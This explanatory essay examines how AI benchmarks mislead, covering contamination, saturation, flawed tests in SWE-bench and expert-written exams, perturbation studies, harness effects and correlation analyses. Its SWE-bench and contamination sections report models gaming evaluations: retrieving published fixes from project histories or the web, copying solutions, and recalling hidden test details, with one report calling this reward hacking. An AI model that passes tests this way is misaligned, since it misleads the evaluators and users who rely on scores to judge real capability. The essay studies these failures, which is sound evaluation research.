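*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. Forty-nine of the benchmarks did nothing about contamination. Fifty had no way to test whether a model's answers survive small changes in the input, and 51 did not test whether a model can express uncertainty, which matters if a doctor will rely on it. Twenty-five left safety and fairness out of their design. The reviewers found a convincing analysis of content validity in 30 and judged that 21 used highly realistic scenarios.

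Three researchers scored the benchmarks, and they agreed well on the five that all of them scored (Fleiss' kappa of 0.78). For the main set, however, each worked alone and had scores suggested by a version of GPT-4o, which may have influenced their own. They also gave a zero whenever public documents lacked the information, so the results measure documentation as well as quality. Some of the criteria matter more than others. For example, half of the benchmarks follow no formal medical standard such as the International Classification of Diseases, but a benchmark for diagnosis could be perfectly good without one.

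### When the best models score the same

A benchmark also loses its usefulness for comparing models when the best ones all get about the same score, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided it by the gap's standard error, SE:

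R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of items with its square root, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top five models on a 500-item test score between 75% and 81%. With √500, or about 22, in the formula, the standard error of the gap is 12 points and the index S is 0.79. With the full 500, the standard error is 2.6 points and S is 0.005, which is in the lowest of the study's five bands. When they tried both versions on their data, the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92). Only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, though most of the others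 moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because extra items reduce the standard error used in the formula. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated than new ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping test items private prevents saturation, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. They disclose that some of them had contributed to the models or evaluations they analysed.

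If the best scores level off near 100%, the models may have mastered the task. If they level off lower, the remaining items might be too hard for current models, or they might be impossible for anyone because the test is faulty. Someone has to look at the items to find out which.

### How SWE-bench can fail a correct fix

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. In each case, a user had reported a fault and a programmer had submitted a change that fixed it. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change. The scoring program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit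 only if every test passes.

Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so a different but equally good fix can fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the original fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import the function by that name, which the user's report does not mention, so a working fix that calls it something else fails immediately. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three faults at once, but the description given to the model covers only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

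Tests can also be too lenient. If the SymPy tests had included only one equation, a patch that solved that equation and got others wrong would have passed. Passing the tests also doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch.

OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slowdown. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. The tests required unstated implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 and checked for behaviour missing from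 the description in 18.8%, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how people interpret coding scores, and a developer whose scores have stopped rising may want to blame the test. But OpenAI had curated this benchmark itself and also reported evidence of contamination in its own model, which makes its findings more credible.

### The highest honest score

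The auditors found flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems, which is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 without knowing the original fix or the hidden tests, the highest honest score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

or about 84%. The best score that OpenAI cited, 80.9%, was just below this. Progress would naturally slow down there even if models were still improving.

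A model that scored 90% would have passed 450 problems, including at least 32 of the flawed ones. It might have reproduced the original fixes from its training data or found a way around the tests, so a score that high would be a reason to check how it passed the flawed problems. A lower score does not rule out either cause, because a model can pass flawed problems and fail sound ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the audit had identified as almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing.

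A model can still solve some flawed problems honestly. It could choose the name `get_annotation` because it fits the project's naming style, or notice all three SymPy faults while reading the code. If the 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82, and a model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 449 out of 500, or 90%. A score of 86% would then not be evidence of anything improper.

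The audit also provides little evidence about the other 362 problems. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. Lenient tests are more likely to be among the problems that models pass, because a lenient test accepts bad patches. Since OpenAI didn't choose the problems at random, the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as a harder test from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

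OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews behind that estimate. Both started from 286 suspect tasks flagged by an automated filter. In the first, AI agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and the count of broken tasks was 249, or 34.1%. Each review only partly corroborates the other, because OpenAI ran both and they relied on the same filter.

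The best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than the ceiling that the audit implies. The review with AI agents found faults that could cause a good solution to fail in 23.3% of tasks, and the engineers found them in 24.7%, which implies a ceiling of about 77% or 75%. These figures exclude tasks whose main fault was lenient tests (4.1% and 9.4% of tasks, respectively), because lenient tests do not lower scores. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, at least 26 more than the higher ceiling allows.

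Some of those passes may be on tasks that were flawed but passable, and others may be the result of copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Errors in expert-written questions

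Questions that experts write specially for a benchmark can have as many errors as the tests examined in the SWE-bench audits, which programmers wrote for another purpose. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random sample and reported errors in about 1 problem in 20. When Epoch AI later analysed how much of the benchmark current models could solve, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed 10% to be cautious.

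Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released in June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. This total includes every problem changed or removed, so the share with a wrong answer may be smaller.

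The errors affected at least one conclusion about what models could do. Epoch had estimated that about 30% of the problems were beyond current models. It subtracted an assumed 10% for errors and concluded that 20% were likely to be out of reach. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, the errors might account for the whole 30%.

Epoch was auditing its own benchmark, which OpenAI had funded, and OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it. That might have tempted Epoch to play down errors, but the 42% it reported is unflattering. Earlier reviewers may have missed so many errors because checking a problem properly can take as long as solving it, and few mathematicians can spend days on someone else's problem. AI systems can now do some of that checking, and OpenAI reports that they also make flaws in coding tests easier to find.

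*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 questions written by subject experts, in fields from mathematics to the humanities. Its developers selected questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This makes the test hard, but it also concentrates errors in it, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, assuming that no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

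FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse used its own literature-searching agent and independent experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse had some interest in showing that its agent could find errors. Scale AI, which helped develop the exam, then ran its own check and found a lower but still high error rate of 18%.

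For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the question or answer was sound.

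Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't used in scoring. The score changes give a better idea of how many revisions affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 10 percentage points across all the text-only questions, and 38 points on those where the team had changed the question or the answer. If its score on the rest stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. The other models' scores give similar figures. This is close to what FutureHouse found, though it looked at only two subjects.

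Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word, and the task was to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The question's author may have had practice in mind, since a programmer who ran the check might well see a rate just below 1.

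The team works for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those it tested. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points and the seven models in the main results gained between 7.8 and 11.5. A broader concern is that the auditors could see where AI models disagreed with the answer key. If they looked hardest at those questions, they would have found more errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them, and the corrected scores would be somewhat too high.

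The corrections left the seven models in the same order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had tied, were now 0.6 points apart. The original exam was therefore about as useful as the corrected one for choosing between these models. But GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the original and 43% on the corrected exam, so the original understated the share of such questions it could answer.

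## Experiments that change the questions or the testing conditions

An audit can show that an answer key is wrong, but it reveals little about how a model reached the answers it got right. Researchers can learn more about that by changing something that should not matter to the capability being tested, such as the names and numbers in a word problem, and running the model again with everything else the same. If the score changes, it depended partly on what they altered.

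In the earlier notation, a score S is the sum of C, what the capability earns, and B, what everything else earns. The change in score between the old version and the new one is then

S(old) − S(new) = B(old) − B(new) + D

where D is what the model loses because the new version is harder. A fall is evidence of an inflated score only if D is close to zero, so a careful experimenter also checks that people find the two versions equally hard. If the score stays put, that is reassuring only about the particular change the experimenter made.

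### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2012, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd schema challenge as an improvement on the Turing test. The test itself pairs sentences that differ by one word, such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" instead of "feared". Changing the verb changes whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators. A program that linked demonstrators with violence and ignored the verb would choose the demonstrators both times and get half the answers right.

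Levesque argued that people solve these sentences by knowing how councils and protesters behave. Good ones are hard to write. "The women stopped taking pills because they were carcinogenic" looks similar but requires no reasoning, since women can't be carcinogenic.

Programs did badly on Levesque's challenge at first, and the best entrant in a 2016 contest got 58% in the opening round. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on thousands of similar sentences, and it scored 90.1% on the challenge. People score between 92% and 96%. The team also built a new collection, using an algorithm to remove many sentences whose answers could be guessed from word associations. The best model scored 79.1% on this collection, and people scored 94%.

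Researchers generally regard the Winograd Schema Challenge as defeated, but they still disagree about whether machines have common sense. Levesque had assumed that a program would need common sense to score well, but language models scored well by learning from a huge amount of text and practicing on the question format. That learning may produce a kind of common sense, but a high score on these sentences cannot show whether it does.

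### New questions for old tests

A more direct way to check an old benchmark is to write a new one that closely matches it. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write roughly 1,200 new word problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers, and checked that people solved both at similar rates, which should keep D small.

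Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The Mistral and Phi families were among the worst affected, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. For a model that scores around 90%, the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size is about 1.2 points, so a drop of 1 or 2 points could be chance, but a drop of 8 is very unlikely to be. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, which suggests memorisation. But that relationship explained only about a third of the variation, so something else also contributed, perhaps training on problems that were similar to GSM8K's but not copied from it.

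Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) of Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* reports that most models did worse when the numbers changed. Several small open models lost a few points, but GPT-4o lost less than one. Some of the drop could come from harder arithmetic, because a template can draw larger numbers than the original problem used.

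Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, lost 17.5 points on such questions, and one small model lost more than 65. This looks like a failure of reasoning, but school word problems rarely include useless facts, so a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis mattered. A trial with schoolchildren would help show how much of the drop comes from that assumption.

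### Do current models still fall?

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 279 competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the altered versions. Some models made the mistake of applying the old method anyway, but the altered problems were also harder, so the whole drop can't be attributed to memorised methods.

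*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 current models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% when a family counted as correct only if every try at every variant was right.

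That second figure is not a fall of the GSM-Symbolic kind. The single-try average already includes the variants, and the stricter score drops if a model slips once for any reason. Four tries at each of four variants make 16 attempts. If a model slipped independently 3% of the time, it would complete

0.97¹⁶ = 61%

of families without an error. The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. That points to particular weaknesses more than to random slips, and 73% of wrong answers came from questions about images.

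Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that one or more of five recent models had failed at least once, so their results overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Google employs the team and sells some of the models. Its *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the test over six months.

The best models also score well on new, difficult questions. Thirty-five researchers contributed to TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 previously unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with access to the web and other tools, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain these scores. Astra initially scored nearly 90%, and its score rose after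 the organisers showed it the official answers and it found mistakes in some of them. Checking only the answers that a model got "wrong" can raise its score but never lower it, though Astra's first score was already high.

In 2024, researchers found that fresh wording lowered the best models' scores only slightly, and these newer results give no sign that the best models now depend on familiar text for these kinds of questions. Weaker models may still do so. Altering medical questions has also lowered scores, but that is a separate matter because people use those scores to make claims about patients.

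### Looking for contamination directly

Researchers who have the training data can search it for the test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, looking for matching runs of 13 words. Such a search misses paraphrases and translations. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang et al., 2023) reports that a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions rivalled GPT-4's scores. Most developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour.

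One way to test for contamination is to give a model the first half of a question and see whether it can recite the rest. A model that reproduces a long, unusual passage has almost certainly seen it, but failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't. OpenAI compares contamination to students seeing an exam in advance, who may not remember the answers but will still do better than students who haven't seen it.

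Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to the text of a question, since training on a passage raises its probability. But ordinary phrases are probable even without such training. Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that methods of this kind barely beat guessing in most of their tests.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a way to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark by shuffling its questions. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. Such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published order a higher probability than each of 999 random shuffles. But the method does not detect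 training on questions that were scattered across different websites or shuffled by the developer.

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training ended doesn't require access to its probabilities. The comparison can overstate contamination if the later questions are harder, or understate it if they are old questions reworded. Writing a new test to match an old one, as GSM1k matches GSM8K, can fail to reveal that a model was trained for that style of question. If a developer trains a model on thousands of problems like those in GSM8K, its scores rise on both tests and the gap between them stays at zero.

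A model can also find answers during the test. The BrowseComp benchmark requires models to search the web for hard-to-find facts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a search can find them. Changing what the model can access during the test might reveal this, but inspecting its training data would not.

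The company Cursor tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an AI auditor judged 63% of the model's successes to have come from retrieving the published fix. When Cursor hid the projects' records of past changes and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to the technology site gmagazine. The drop was 14 percentage points, not 14%, and it followed both restrictions. The widely repeated claim that the model loses 14% without the internet probably comes from this result.

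Cursor sells a competing model, so it has an interest in the result. But the figures fit with OpenAI's audits of the same benchmark, which implied that a model could score at most about 75% to 77% without cheating. The model's score was well above that range with the answers available and slightly below it without them.

The figures also show that a model may retrieve an answer it could have worked out itself. If 63% of successes came from retrieval, those successes made up about 55 of the 87 points. Closing off the retrieval routes lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve around three-quarters of those tasks unaided.

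### Prompts, harnesses and providers

Cursor's change removed a way of cheating, but changes in testing conditions that have nothing to do with cheating can move a score just as far. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the standard error of a score near 77% is 3 points, and Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant, so the prompt may have had little or no effect. Still, because a single model's scores covered this range, a score of 74% for one model and 80% for another does not by itself show that the second knows more science.

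Switching the harness had a larger effect, changing scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A poor harness can therefore keep a good model from performing as well as it could.

CAIS found that GPT models did better on SWE-bench Pro in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, than with plain access to a command line. The gain was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the later GPT-5.4, so the measured progress between the two models depends heavily on the harness. If these figures are percentage points, GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5 is 21 points larger on the plain command line.

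An open model's score also depends on which company runs it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when busy, and Epoch AI deliberately counted those failures as wrong answers, which it does not do in its regular evaluations. The low scores are useful to someone choosing a provider, but they are evidence about the service and don't show that the model knows less science.

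### ARC-AGI and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form of his formula, the efficiency on one task is

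generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has met before, priors are what it started with, and experience is what it has learned from since. A program that needs a million games to play well is less intelligent by this measure than a person who plays equally well after a hundred, if their priors are comparable.

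Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a transformation, such as objects falling as if under gravity, and must apply the same rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. Chollet published 800 tasks and kept 200 hidden so that nobody could train on them.

The hidden tasks prevent a system from memorising individual answers, but a developer can still train it for this type of puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, very small by current standards, that the company trained only on ARC data. The company reports that the model solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. If these results are right, a high score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks does not require general ability.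 Chollet's definition accounts for the model's practice on similar grids by counting it as experience, but leaderboard percentages are not adjusted for it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. A player has to work out the goal and the controls by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested around 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with that baseline.

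ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people solved every game, not that each person solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The human baseline leaves out players who gave up on a level, so it is harder to match than a typical person's performance.

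*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026 on the day the model launched, reports two sets of scores, one for each of two testing setups. Both sets come from "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish but which pass through developers' servers when it tests their models. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations into summaries.

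| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch post gave a score of 99.9% and claimed that Astra had saturated the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Astra's two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort. With effort held constant, the harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

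OpenAI had set out its case for the richer harness in July. It found that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Both are ordinary settings in OpenAI's products, and neither gives the model any information about the games.

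ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent way to compare companies, and thinks that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to cope with it. Tailored harnesses also call for caution because they can give a model help that the human testers didn't have. In the PRO-LONG setup, for example, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own route-finding program for a maze game. ARC Prize therefore treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

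The right score depends on the claim. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. Learning a game requires memory, so a harness that removes some of it also removes part of what Chollet wanted to measure. The 99.9% figure is also the relevant one for a claim about what a customer can build with Astra. The Standard score measures something narrower, how well a model manages with only the notes it writes for itself, and it is the only one of the two that can fairly be compared with another model's Standard score.

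Neither score is enough to show that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize said before the launch that saturating the test would not prove this, and TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games are small, follow fixed rules and always have a definite goal, unlike most work people do.

### Why rankings may survive when scores do not

A benchmark can still be useful for comparing models even if their scores fall on new questions. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one.

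Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than earlier models did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if years of competition had taught researchers to fit the old photographs. The new photographs were probably harder. The drop disappeared when the team chose the new photographs that human labellers agreed about most often. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to an error in matching the difficulty of the two sets, which left 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points unexplained.

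The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases a more general defence of benchmarks on this. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that models' scores often fail to carry over to new data but their rankings do, and that researchers need the ranking to choose the better of two methods. Similarly, the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised language models' scores but hardly changed their order.

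Suppose that model 1 is more capable than model 2. The benchmark ranks them correctly as long as

B₂ − B₁ < C₁ − C₂

which means that any extra help model 2 gets from other sources is smaller than model 1's lead in capability. Competitors on ImageNet mostly trained on the same set of photographs, so B was similar for all of them. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some prepare for the tests much more than others. A developer may even submit a special version of a model to a leaderboard.

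In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared older language models with newer ones trained with similar amounts of computing. The newer models did better on GSM8K and on a popular test of general knowledge. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on each type of question, the advantage largely vanished. They propose giving all models this practice before ranking them, so that the models are more equally prepared. Outsiders can do this with open models, but usually not with those that companies keep on their own servers.

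The choice of harness can also change how models rank. With the Standard harness, Astra leads Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 by 62.7% to 30.2%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, and TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia also cleared every level. These results come from the harnesses' builders and may be on the public games, so they can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9%. If they hold up on unseen games, though, Astra's 32.5-point lead disappears when each model has a harness that suits it.

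## Statistical comparison of benchmarks across many models

Researchers can study many benchmarks at once, without altering the questions or the harness, by running many models on them and checking which benchmarks rank the models in a similar order. If two reasoning benchmarks rank the models similarly and a knowledge benchmark ranks them differently, that is some evidence that the reasoning benchmarks share something that knowledge doesn't explain.

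### Crossing constructs with formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a design for checking convergent and discriminant validity together. The researcher measures each of several constructs by each of several methods, then correlates every measure with every other. The design uses several methods because two tests can agree just because they share a method. If both are multiple-choice, for instance, a model that is good at spotting implausible options will do well on both.

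Suppose researchers test the same models on medical knowledge and logical reasoning, each in a multiple-choice and a written format. The table gives three invented sets of correlations they might find.

| Pair of tests | Constructs separate | Format dominates | Everything agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice, medical written | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning multiple-choice, reasoning written | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
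| Medical multiple-choice, reasoning multiple-choice | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Medical written, reasoning written | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Medical multiple-choice, reasoning written | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Medical written, reasoning multiple-choice | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The "constructs separate" results would support validity, because tests of the same construct would agree most even when their formats differ. If format dominates, a model's score depends more on its skill with multiple-choice questions than on its medical knowledge or reasoning. If all the tests agree, convergent validity looks excellent, but the researchers have no statistical grounds for reporting medical knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities.

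### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this design to published benchmarks. These do not come in crossed sets, so the researchers grouped them by the construct each benchmark's developers had named. They collected 17 capability benchmarks in four groups (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 safety benchmarks in seven groups, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The 53 models came from 31 families, and the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

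The researchers excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They excluded four more because the models' rankings depended on whether their answers were in the right format. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

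ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. It equals 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

The capability benchmarks mostly correlated with one another, whatever construct they were meant to measure. Reasoning tests correlated well with one another, but about as well with knowledge tests. Summarisation was the exception. With it excluded, the average correlation between capability tests of the same construct was no higher than the average between tests of different constructs.

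Some of this agreement may come from how the researchers ran the tests. They told models to answer most multiple-choice questions with only a letter, and initially limited output to five tokens (words or pieces of words). Many models therefore could not write out their working, which may have made the reasoning tests depend more on what the models already knew.

Safety benchmarks for the same construct often gave inconsistent results. Many of the correlations within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text were close to zero or negative, and the average within-construct correlation was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were slightly more strongly correlated with capability tests than with tests of other safety constructs. Some of the correlations with capability were negative. For example, WMDP, an unsafe-behaviour test, measures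 knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model that knows more science will tend to look less safe on it.

These patterns held both among the 27 models released before October 2024 and among the 26 released later, so they are not due to old, weak models.

### Agreement that comes from the format

Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race, so researchers can cross constructs with methods as Campbell and Fiske intended. If these benchmarks measure gender bias as such, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. Correlations within a benchmark were higher by 0.72 on average, so the scores depended far more on how the test was built than on which group it was about.

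The researchers also looked at how the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks are scored. Some are multiple-choice, some compare a written answer with a fixed key, and some use another language model as a judge. They ran a partial Mantel test, a regression that predicts how closely two benchmarks agree from whether they share a construct and whether they share a format. The coefficient for a shared format was 0.275 and the coefficient for a shared construct was 0.138. When they grouped the formats into two categories, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for construct fell to −0.058.

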